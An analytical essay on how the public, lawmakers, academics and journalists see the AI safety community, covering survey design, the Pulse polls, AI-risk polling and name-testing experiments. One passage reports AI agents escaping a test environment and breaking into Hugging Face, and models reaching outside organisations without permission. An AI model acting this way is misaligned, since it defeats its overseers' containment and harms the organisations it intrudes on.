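# How the AI safety community can find out how outsiders see it, and why insiders misjudge their public image

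## Who the outsiders are and what they can have opinions about

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them share forums, funders and social ties. They disagree about many things, such as whether governments should pause AI development or only slow it, but most take seriously the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, at worst an existential one (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). An insider is anyone who works in this community or identifies with it, and everyone else is an outsider. Insiders often have strong views on what outsiders think of them, usually without having measured it.

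The community has no procedure for joining. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared membership to being a progressive or a conservative, because people belong by sharing certain concerns. He distinguished members from the many Americans who expect AI to do some vague harm, since members' fears are more detailed and more dire. He counted several people who build AI systems for a living as members, but a law professor who calls for the same rules as members do and never uses the label could be classed as an insider or an outsider.

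The name "AI safety" is also ambiguous. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a broad use of the phrase, which covers any accident, misuse or other harm from AI, from a narrow one that gives priority to catastrophic and existential harm. Insiders switch between the two. An outsider who hears "AI safety" may well think of a self-driving car that fails to brake, and if a pollster then asks what she thinks of "the AI safety community", her answer will partly reflect her opinion of self-driving cars.

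### Where the community came from

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he wrote about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, probability and cognitive bias, and the rationalist community grew up around it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Academics also studied the subject at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a standard introduction to the subject for students.

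Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, began with charity. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you also ought to give up a good deal to help children far away. GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do, followed in 2007, and in 2009 William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Some effective altruists later reasoned that future people matter too, and that there could be enormously many of them, so preventing extinction should be among the highest priorities. This view is called longtermism. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the people thinking about extinction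 and the people thinking about charity partly overlapped.

Most AI researchers largely ignored the worry until it took a technical form. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned it into five engineering problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that list as the field's first technical agenda. One of the five is reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in its objective. Another is how to supervise work too large for people to check. In 2023 hundreds of AI professors and company leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

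The community's image became a practical matter in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into outside organisations without permission. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years building models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported. His post drew more than 100 million views. Lawmakers reacted within days. Coxon's resignation did much to prompt Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans,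 founded a caucus in November to confront the security risks of advanced models (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The backlash fell on EA, which Trump administration officials attacked by name, including in a White House memo. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, read these attacks as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

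### Why outsiders see one group

Some academic researchers, as well as hostile commentators, treat all this as a single movement. Shazeda Ahmed began studying the field with colleagues at Princeton in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that the circles around EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They base this on four kinds of activity: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In an earlier essay, *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), Ahmed wrote that people from those circles made up most of the advocates of AI safety, but that a growing number of newcomers had no tie to them. These newcomers still had to pass through institutions that the older circles had shaped.

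That estimate may be out of date. Transformer reports that applications to one large training programme for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years and that the subject is now popular in ordinary computer science departments. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that has expanded to include governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to its critics.

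An outsider who equates effective altruism (EA) with AI safety is making a fairly big mistake, but one who guesses that an AI safety organisation has EA money will often be right. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and pointed out that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. However, Transformer finds that donors with ties to EA dominate the funding of AI safety. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, and is also Transformer's own main funder.

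Critics tend not to distinguish AI safety from effective altruism (EA). Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported that Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, called EA the ideological force behind the AI safety movement. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a coordinated network, and its evidence includes an old EA Forum account. From a different political direction, *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up an argument that ties AI safety to a bundle of seven ideologies, including EA and rationalism.

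Reporters who try to be careful also struggle to sort people into factions. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public-radio guide to the factions, separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly fund them, but then puts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists. The Standard places him in rationalism, which it calls a neighbouring movement.

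Polls about EA, polls about the danger of AI and polls about the AI safety community measure opinions on three different subjects. A result for one applies to the others only if someone shows that respondents connect them.

### Four audiences

Most members of the general public know the AI safety community, if at all, only through a few people in the news. They will never read its research, but they influence what happens with AI through votes, ballot measures and calls to their representatives.

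Elected officials and their staff have to decide whom to meet, whose draft text to trust, and how much an association will hurt them within their own party. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle to get their attention. After Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had arranged with one member, and they asked questions such as how much time was left, according to a magazine account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. A legislator who asks that question wants an adviser, and may not care whether computer science professors respect that adviser.

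Academic AI researchers outside AI safety judge a paper by its methods, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether it cites earlier work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the community off as "very fringe".

Journalists are one audience, and much of what the other three know about the community comes through them. Working on deadline, they decide which people to interview and how to describe them.

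The same thing can earn trust from one of these audiences and lose it with another. When safety researchers post a result on LessWrong within days, they can give a congressional aide current information, but an academic may think they are avoiding peer review. Mowshowitz writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, persuaded Representative Greg Casar to take existential risk seriously. The same book is unlikely to reassure a professor who already suspects the community of being a religion. The community therefore has a different reputation with each of the four audiences, and an average across them would not describe any one audience's opinion.

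### Awareness, issue attitude, movement attitude, salience

People who discuss the community's image tend to run four things together.

Awareness is whether a person knows that the community exists. Claimed awareness is the share of respondents who say they have heard of something, and assessed awareness is the share who can also show, in their own words or on a test question, that they know what it is. The two can differ widely. In early 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 12% of American adults claimed to have heard of EA, but estimated that only 1–2% really had.

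An issue attitude is what a person thinks about AI risk or AI regulation. A movement attitude is what she thinks about the people and organisations that campaign or work on AI risk. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things she cares about or votes on.

Take an invented respondent, Dana, who is 51 and drives a school bus in Ohio.

| Measure | Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard of the AI safety community? | No |
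| Issue attitude | Could AI threaten humanity's survival? | Yes, very likely |
| Movement attitude | What do you think of the people who work on AI risk? | No idea, who are they? |
| Salience | Which issues will decide your vote? | Prices, health care, the schools |

A campaigner who sees only Dana's fear of AI counts her as a supporter, though she isn't one yet. A gloomier insider notices that she has never heard of the community and concludes that its message has failed, although she already believes much of it. If the questionnaire has no "don't know" box, Dana ticks "somewhat favourable" for the people who work on AI risk because safety sounds like a good thing, and the pollster records an attitude towards the movement that she doesn't have.

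Any of the four can also change without the others. If a company proposes a data centre two miles from Dana's house, AI may become her top concern even though she knows no more about the community than before. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from the November congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so the figure doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking of extinction and how many of their electricity bill. Soon after Coxon resigned, the pollster David Shor found that AI ranked 22nd among 39 issues, even though 64% of voters thought it could threaten humanity's survival.

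### What insiders believe about all this

A metaperception is a belief about how others see oneself or one's group. Robinson voiced one when he told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Singer voiced another when he wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that most people who know EA's tenets support it. Both may be right. But if only one or two adults in a hundred know what EA is, Singer's claim covers very few people and leaves open how everyone else would react on first hearing the name.

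Some insiders have started counting the politicians who share their concerns. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) graded members of the next Congress on their public statements and found 42 senators and 120 representatives who take catastrophic AI risk seriously. He had the AI model Claude do the first round of grading, then checked nearly all the senators himself and the House less thoroughly. The tally is probably a better guide to Congress than the mood at a conference. However, it covers only what politicians were willing to say publicly about the issue, not their views of the AI safety community. A senator can get an A and still want nothing to do with that community.

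A metaperception can be checked only if it specifies an audience and an object. "People think we're a cult" is too vague because "people" could mean voters or White House staff, and "we" could mean EA or everyone who worries about AI. A researcher could check a claim like "Most congressional aides who have met us would take a second meeting." When claims are this specific, how closely insiders' metaperceptions match what outsiders think is an empirical question.

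## Surveying the public

Nobody appears to have surveyed Americans about the AI safety community by name. The best available model for such a survey is Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a large survey of US adults about charity, AI and EA. Its first wave ran from July to September 2024, and its second, with about 5,600 respondents, ran from February to April 2025. *Pulse* didn't cover the community's reputation, but its methods would suit such a survey with few changes. They also show how much work it takes to find out whether someone has any opinion about a small movement.

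### Who gets asked

A pollster starts with a sampling frame, the list or population from which she picks respondents. For its April 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) picked registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached them by landline, cellphone or text message. Pulse drew its respondents from CloudResearch's online panels, whose members had signed up to answer surveys. Dana, the invented bus driver from Ohio, could turn up in the Fox poll if she is registered to vote and answers her phone, but in Pulse only if she does paid surveys.

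People who take paid surveys may differ from people who don't, and Rethink Priorities took several steps to limit this problem. Respondents learned the subject only after they had entered the survey, so people with a special interest in charity couldn't seek it out. CloudResearch used quotas for age, sex, race, income, region, education and party, which kept the sample from being badly unbalanced. Of the 8,034 people who started the survey in the first wave, 4,890 were kept in the sample. The rest quit, failed attention checks, looked like bots or duplicates, or repeatedly claimed to know things that don't exist.

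The analyst corrects any remaining imbalance by weighting each group to its true share of the population. In an invented example, 60% of the sample has a degree, compared with 40% of the country, and 2% of graduates but only 0.5% of non-graduates know what EA is. The raw sample gives a figure of 1.4%, and weighting lowers it to 1.1%. Pulse uses a more elaborate method called multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model estimates the answer for every combination of traits, such as Republican women in their fifties in Ohio without a degree. The analyst then averages these estimates, weighting each by that combination's share of the population in census data.

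This adjustment corrects only for traits in the model. If people who spend all day online are more likely both to join a survey panel and to have come across EA, adjusting for age and education won't fully remove the bias. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and adds that estimates of something rare are especially unreliable, because the sample may happen to include a cluster of people who know about it. Twenty-five more such people in the first wave would have raised estimated awareness of EA by half a percentage point, a large change when the estimate is about 1%.

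### Who has really heard of it

Pulse showed respondents a list of terms and asked which ones they had heard of. In both waves about 12% of adults would have ticked effective altruism. The list also contained "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a lure item, meaning an invented name that shows how many people claim to know things that do not exist. Eight percent had heard of that too. Respondents also saw lists of organisations and people, and Rethink Priorities estimated these shares for the second wave:

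| Item | Adults who claim to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Effective giving | 21% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Sam Altman | 18% |
| FTX | 16% |
| **Effective altruism** | **12%** |
| *Globally Neutral Advocacy (invented)* | *8%* |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Longtermism | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom | 1–2% |
| *An invented person* | *1–2%* |

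By Pulse's better measure, 1–2% of Americans know EA. Subtracting the share who claim to recognise the lure, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", from the share who claim to recognise "effective altruism" gives 4%, which is two to four times too high. The subtraction assumes that people falsely recognise both terms equally often, and there is no reason why they should. For longtermism, the same subtraction gives an impossible minus 3%.

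False recognition depends heavily on the name. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) included an invented firm called Moros in a list of technology companies, and only 1.8% of registered voters claimed to recognize it. "Moros" means nothing to most people. "Globally Neutral Advocacy" is made of familiar words, as is "effective altruism", and respondents who know the words may honestly think they know the phrase. A pollster can therefore use an invented name to detect that claimed awareness is inflated, but not to measure how inflated it is for any other item on the list.

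Pulse therefore asked anyone who ticked EA whether they had at least a basic understanding of the term and, if so, to explain it in their own words. A trained coder and the AI model Claude Sonnet each sorted the explanations, and Rethink Priorities reviewed those on which they disagreed. An answer passed the "stringent" standard if it clearly referred to a core idea of EA, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or to a figure associated with the movement. A vaguer answer that pointed in the right direction passed the "permissive" standard. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. About 1% of adults passed the stringent standard and 1–2% the permissive one.

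The test can also fail people who have heard of EA, such as someone who once heard a podcast about it but has forgotten what it was. That is mostly the right result for a study of reputation, since a person who can't say anything about a movement is unlikely to have much of an opinion about it, although a vague bad feeling could remain after the facts are forgotten. Researchers who can't afford open answers can fall back on comparing terms. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* points out, in discussing an earlier survey, that such comparisons may still be possible for a reader who distrusts the absolute figures. In the table, for example, it's fairly safe to conclude that more people have come across FTX than GiveWell.

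The order of the questions also matters. Pulse described EA only at the end, and only to people who hadn't heard of it. If the description had come first, everyone would have heard of EA from the survey itself before being asked whether they knew of it.

### What the few who know EA think of it

In the second wave, 65–70% of those who knew what EA is felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative, depending on how strictly awareness was defined. For the first wave, *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) reported that 51% of the stringently aware were positive and 38% negative, compared with 70% and 22% of the permissively aware. An insider could easily read two stories into these numbers: that EA recovered between 2024 and 2025, and that people like EA less the better they know it.

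Neither holds up well, mainly because there are so few people behind the percentages. One percent of 5,600 is 56. If 65% of 56 people are positive, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 53% to 77%. The first wave's stringent group was smaller still, at fewer than 50 people. The change from 51% to somewhere between 65% and 70% is a gap of 14 to 19 points, while the margin on a difference between two groups this small is about 19 points. Rethink Priorities accordingly reports no reliable change.

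Weighting widens these margins further, because counting some respondents more than others has the same effect as surveying fewer people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a "design effect" of 1.68 from the weights in a survey of 1,330 adults. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so it rises from 2.7 points, the figure for a simple random sample of that size, to 3.5. A similar design effect would raise Pulse's 12 points to about 16. The margin that newspapers print under a poll applies to the whole sample, and careful pollsters add that subgroup results are less certain, as Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* does. Pulse would need roughly 38,000 respondents to measure the attitudes of the stringently aware to within 5 points. Recruiting people who already know EA would probably cost less.

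The FTX scandal is a second problem for the idea that familiarity breeds dislike. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who publicly promoted EA and turned out to be a fraudster. In the first wave, nine respondents mentioned the scandal when they explained what EA is, and all nine felt negative about EA. They made up more than half of the respondents who felt negative, so there were at most 17 in total. The coding rules counted a reference to Bankman-Fried as stringent awareness, so someone who knew EA only as something he supported went into the well-informed group and lowered its average opinion of EA.

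In the second wave, people who knew of both EA and FTX rated EA lower than those who knew only of EA (an average of 4.4 against 5.6 among the stringently aware). The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the scandal changed anyone's mind. As Rethink Priorities noted after the first wave, people who already disliked EA may have been glad of a concrete example.

Everyone else, representing nearly 99% of the country, got a short description. It said that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, gave comparing charities as an example, and mentioned global poverty, factory farming and AI as causes. In response, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. With thousands of respondents the sampling error is small, but the 57% is a reaction to a friendly introduction. It's hard to be against evidence and doing good, and the description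 left out everything a critic would bring up. Other names or descriptions could produce other reactions. The positive share had also slipped a little since the first wave, most of all among Republicans, where it fell from 59% in 2024 to 50% in 2025.

### What the public thinks about AI

Ignorance is mostly not a problem when surveys ask about AI itself, because nearly everyone has some view of it. In late September 2026 those views were gloomy. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view and 8% thought development too slow. That poll used a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random selection, so it doesn't share Pulse's main weakness. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human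 survival. The parties differ in degree. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

When a pollster names a danger and asks whether you are concerned about it, you don't have to think of the danger yourself. The Existential Risk Observatory tried to avoid this by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. It counted anyone who listed AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, then 15%, and then 24% in the fourth survey. The fourth survey had only 300 respondents, and the post calls the method rough because some respondents plainly didn't take the questions seriously. Still,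 24% is far below 73%, and much of the difference probably comes from naming the danger in the question, though the dates differ too.

Pollsters can also learn what people have in mind by asking open questions. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a notable share of answers to Pew's open question about the risks of AI mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents that act on their own, whereas many insiders would choose the agents.

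People can also say they are concerned about AI without worrying about it much. In the early 2025 Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities found that 37% of people worried "only a little bit" about the impact of AI on their lives and on society, and 19% not at all. To measure salience, pollsters need to make people choose between issues, which ratings don't do well. When Rethink Priorities had people rate ten causes one at a time, nearly every cause scored much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important". Only the comparison between causes was informative, and AI risk ranked in the bottom half, well behind cancer research and mental health.

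Election polls show something similar, though AI is rising in the rankings. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that in July voters wanted candidates to talk about the economy far more than any other issue. David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, but also found that no other issue had gained as much importance. After Coxon's resignation, AI reached 22nd, about level with crime, and Shor said in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that its salience had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* used the firm's polling to report that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This can be true even with AI at 29th of 39, because those three issues may rank low as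 well.

Lakshya Jain, who runs polling at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that concern about AI is high but its salience is low because the danger stays theoretical until voters notice AI's effects in their own lives. Once the danger becomes real to them, they say, opinion can move quickly. The jump in September fits this explanation, but the new rank may not last, since a single week of news produced much of it.

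### Why support for regulation isn't support for its advocates

In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The public largely agrees with the community on this policy, but insiders may mistake that for support for the community itself. People can want a rule while distrusting, disliking or never having heard of those who ask for it. In a single questionnaire reported by Labow, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI and only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. If voters can separate the policy from politicians they know well, they can presumably separate it from campaigners they don't know.

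Support also shrinks under some kinds of questioning. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a habit called acquiescence. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, contains both bare statements and questions that give arguments for and against. Between 82% and 86% agreed with the bare statements, such as one saying that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support was lower when voters first read both sides, ranging from 55% for shared international safety standards to 70% for cybersecurity requirements. The policies differ, so acquiescence can't be the whole reason for the gap. A cleaner test would give half the sample the opposite statement and count how many agree.

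The alternatives offered matter even more. In that poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems when the other choice was no regulation, which 17% preferred. When the other choice was regulatory guardrails, 21% preferred the ban and 66% preferred the guardrails. Both supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore accurately cite the poll as evidence that the public agrees with them.

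Question order may have added something too. If respondents saw the questions in the order in which the AI Policy Institute prints them, they had read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control several times before they had to say whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. (Concern won, by 56% to 18%.)

The AI Policy Institute isn't neutral, because it advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* puts it. The opening summary of its write-up of the June poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), highlights the off switch, which had the highest of the three agreement figures at 86%. The title is also a bit misleading. The poll found majorities for safety rules, but a reader could take the title to mean that most voters side with the AI safety movement.

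Sponsors can get a helpful number without faking anything, because they choose the questions and the headline. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and even after a summer of alarming news, only 30% chose to stop the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the US must develop it faster than China. Many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer slowing down when a poll offers that option.

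Pollsters with no stake in AI policy also find that the public is worried about AI, so sponsors didn't invent that worry. Sponsors do influence how strong a measure the public appears to support. But sponsored polls can also produce results that are unflattering to the sponsor. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with ties to EA, paid for the first wave of Pulse, which reported that hardly anyone knows what EA is.

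Pulse also gives a reason not to attribute every answer to acquiescence. Respondents agreed that AI poses a significant danger to humanity, and they also agreed with a statement that put ethical problems such as biased algorithms ahead of speculative harms. A tendency to agree with any statement would explain both answers, but not why respondents leaned against a third statement, that AI development should accelerate, or why those who agreed with the warnings tended to reject it. Rethink Priorities concludes that the public worries about both kinds of harm and doesn't share the rivalry between advocates who specialise in one or the other.

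Other respondents, like Dana without a "don't know" box, make up an opinion on the spot. Two polls from the spring of 2026 suggest how common this may be. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, which leaves 28% who were neutral or unsure. About seven weeks later, Fox News found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable, which leaves 3%. The polls probably differed in how easily respondents could stay neutral, because opinion may have shifted a little in seven weeks, but a quarter of voters are unlikely to have made up their minds. If the format of a question can produce that many opinions about AI, which everyone has heard of, it could produce nearly all of the opinions in a poll about the AI safety community.

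### The survey that doesn't exist

The closest thing to a poll about AI safety organisations is a survey about companies, which didn't include MIRI or the other research and campaign groups. Alvarez and colleagues found in March 2026 that 74% of registered voters had heard of OpenAI and 47% had heard of Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. But the survey had no follow-up question, and it took place while Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was in the news. Voters may know the company's name from that dispute, or from using its products, without connecting it to AI safety.

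No later wave of Pulse seems to have appeared either, although Rethink Priorities expected to run a third in 2025. Fieldwork for the second wave ended in April 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and the White House's attacks on EA. Awareness of EA has quite possibly risen since then, and people who first heard of it from a hostile memo may not share the mild goodwill of 2025. But awareness can also fade. Rethink Priorities found that the share of adults who recognised FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves, which were about half a year apart.

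A survey of public views of the AI safety community could borrow most of Pulse's design. It would first ask respondents, without showing them a list, which people or groups they think of as warning about the dangers of AI. It would then show a list of real and invented organisations, and anyone who ticked one would have to explain what it does. The attitude question would include a "no opinion" option. Respondents would read a description of the community only after answering these questions, and some would get a version written by a critic. Questions about regulation would go to a separate half of the sample, so that respondents who had just asked for stricter rules wouldn't feel obliged to like the people who want them.

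## Testing names and messages, and insiders' predictions of the results

Pulse gave everyone who hadn't heard of EA the same friendly description, so it can't show how they would have reacted to a different description or a different name. Insiders have long argued over whether to present their work as effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk reduction or simply AI safety. Rethink Priorities points out that they have argued with almost no data, although the question is largely empirical. An experiment can settle it, at least for the wordings it tests.

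### How random assignment works

Suppose 50% of respondents in one poll like the name "existential risk reduction", and a year later 60% of respondents in another poll like "AI safety". The second name may be better, but the news may also have changed, or the second pollster may have used a different panel. A researcher can rule out these other explanations by taking a single sample and having a computer randomly assign each person to read one name or the other. The assignment doesn't depend on anyone's age, party or mood, so two large groups will be alike on average, even in ways the researcher never thought to measure. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

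The result is only an average, since nobody learns what Dana would have said about the name she didn't see. Luck also makes any two groups differ a little. Say that 700 people read each version and rate it on a seven-point scale, and that ratings typically lie about 1.5 points from their average (an assumed figure). The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/700 + 1/700) ≈ 0.16 points.

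An experiment of this size will nearly always detect a difference of a third of a point but will usually miss a difference of a tenth of a point.

A randomized test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two versions. If both the name and the description change, researchers can't tell which mattered, so to test a name they have to keep the description the same. Rethink Priorities did this for two pairs of names. For one pair, some Americans read a sentence about pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology under the heading "existential risk reduction", while others read the same sentence under "global catastrophic risk reduction".

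### Three pilots on names and descriptions

That comparison was a small part of three pilot studies from 2024. In one of them, about 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes, without the causes' names. For each cause, respondents saw either a moderate or a controversial description, chosen at random, so about 700 people read each one. The moderate description of work on AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction. Respondents then rated how much they would like a movement that promotes giving resources to the cause.

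The controversial descriptions generally did worse than the moderate ones, but the gap varied widely. It was large for factory farming and the welfare of possible digital minds, and not visible for climate change or pandemics. Rethink Priorities put AI risk in neither group. The controversial description of pandemics warned that one could destroy humanity, and people liked it just as much as the moderate version. Talk of the end of humanity therefore doesn't always put people off, although Covid-19 may have made them unusually willing to hear it about pandemics. Even a clear gap for AI wouldn't have shown that campaigners should drop the word "extinction", because only the moderate version mentioned research and regulation, and people may have liked that.

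For another pilot, Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group rated names alone, another rated descriptions alone, and the third rated names and descriptions together. The items included effective altruism, longtermism, several phrases about catastrophic risk, and, as a benchmark, "positive action", a vague phrase that hardly anyone would object to. AI safety wasn't included. Most names got lower ratings on their own than with a description, mainly because more people stayed neutral about phrases they couldn't interpret. The exceptions were "effective giving" and "high impact giving", which people liked at once. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was rated just below them.

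Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Even people who read only the description rated it poorly, so the name, which is abstract and sounds like an ideology, was not the only problem. The description said that influencing the future, potentially hundreds or thousands of years away, is a key moral priority. A different description might have been rated higher.

The remaining pilot did not randomize wording. About 1,200 UK adults each rated seven items, all with names and descriptions. AI safety (an average of 6.00 out of 7), global catastrophic risk reduction (5.95) and pandemic preparedness scored highest. Effective altruism, effective giving (5.65) and action on climate change scored slightly lower, and longtermism (4.75) scored lowest by a wide margin.

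Averages on a seven-point scale are hard to interpret, so Rethink Priorities also reported the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person rates one item above another, and ties usually count as half:

P(A rated above B) + ½ × P(A and B rated the same).

A value of 50% means that neither item has an advantage. The estimate for effective giving over longtermism was about 70%, so people who had to choose between the two would pick effective giving by more than two to one. That needn't mean that 70% of people feel strongly about it, since the result is also 70% if 55 people in 100 rate effective giving higher, 15 rate longtermism higher and 30 rate them the same. David Moss of Rethink Priorities gave further values in reply to a reader: 78% for AI safety over longtermism, 61% for AI safety over effective giving, and 51%, practically a tie, for AI safety over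 global catastrophic risk reduction.

This ranking doesn't show that the British like the AI safety community better than they like EA, though an insider could easily read it that way. Respondents rated AI safety under the moderate description from the American pilot, which names a goal that almost nobody opposes and doesn't mention who pursues it, so their answers are issue attitudes. The ratings of EA come closer to a movement attitude because its description began with the words "A movement", though most respondents had presumably never heard of it. Goals may well get higher ratings than movements whatever the subject.

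Moss also warned that people who rate seven items together tend to compare them, so longtermism may have looked worse beside pandemic preparedness than it would have alone. He wrote that each respondent should see only one name if the aim is to estimate how many people would take an interest in it on its own. Pandemic preparedness scored well on how much people liked it, but relatively few wanted to learn more about it. AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction led on both measures. Rethink Priorities asked readers not to revise their views much until larger studies had repeated these results.

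### Which warnings about AI move people

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as like a name, and they have to decide which danger to mention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), alongside different alternatives. This technique, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message important.

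Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

The paper presents this as experimental validation of its argument that campaigners should talk about concrete harms, but the evidence is weaker than that. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether any message changed anyone's attitude. A ranking always puts something last, even if every message in it works. Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score for mental health, and without it that theme would have come out level. Respondents also had to guess what would move them to act, which people may not know about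 themselves.

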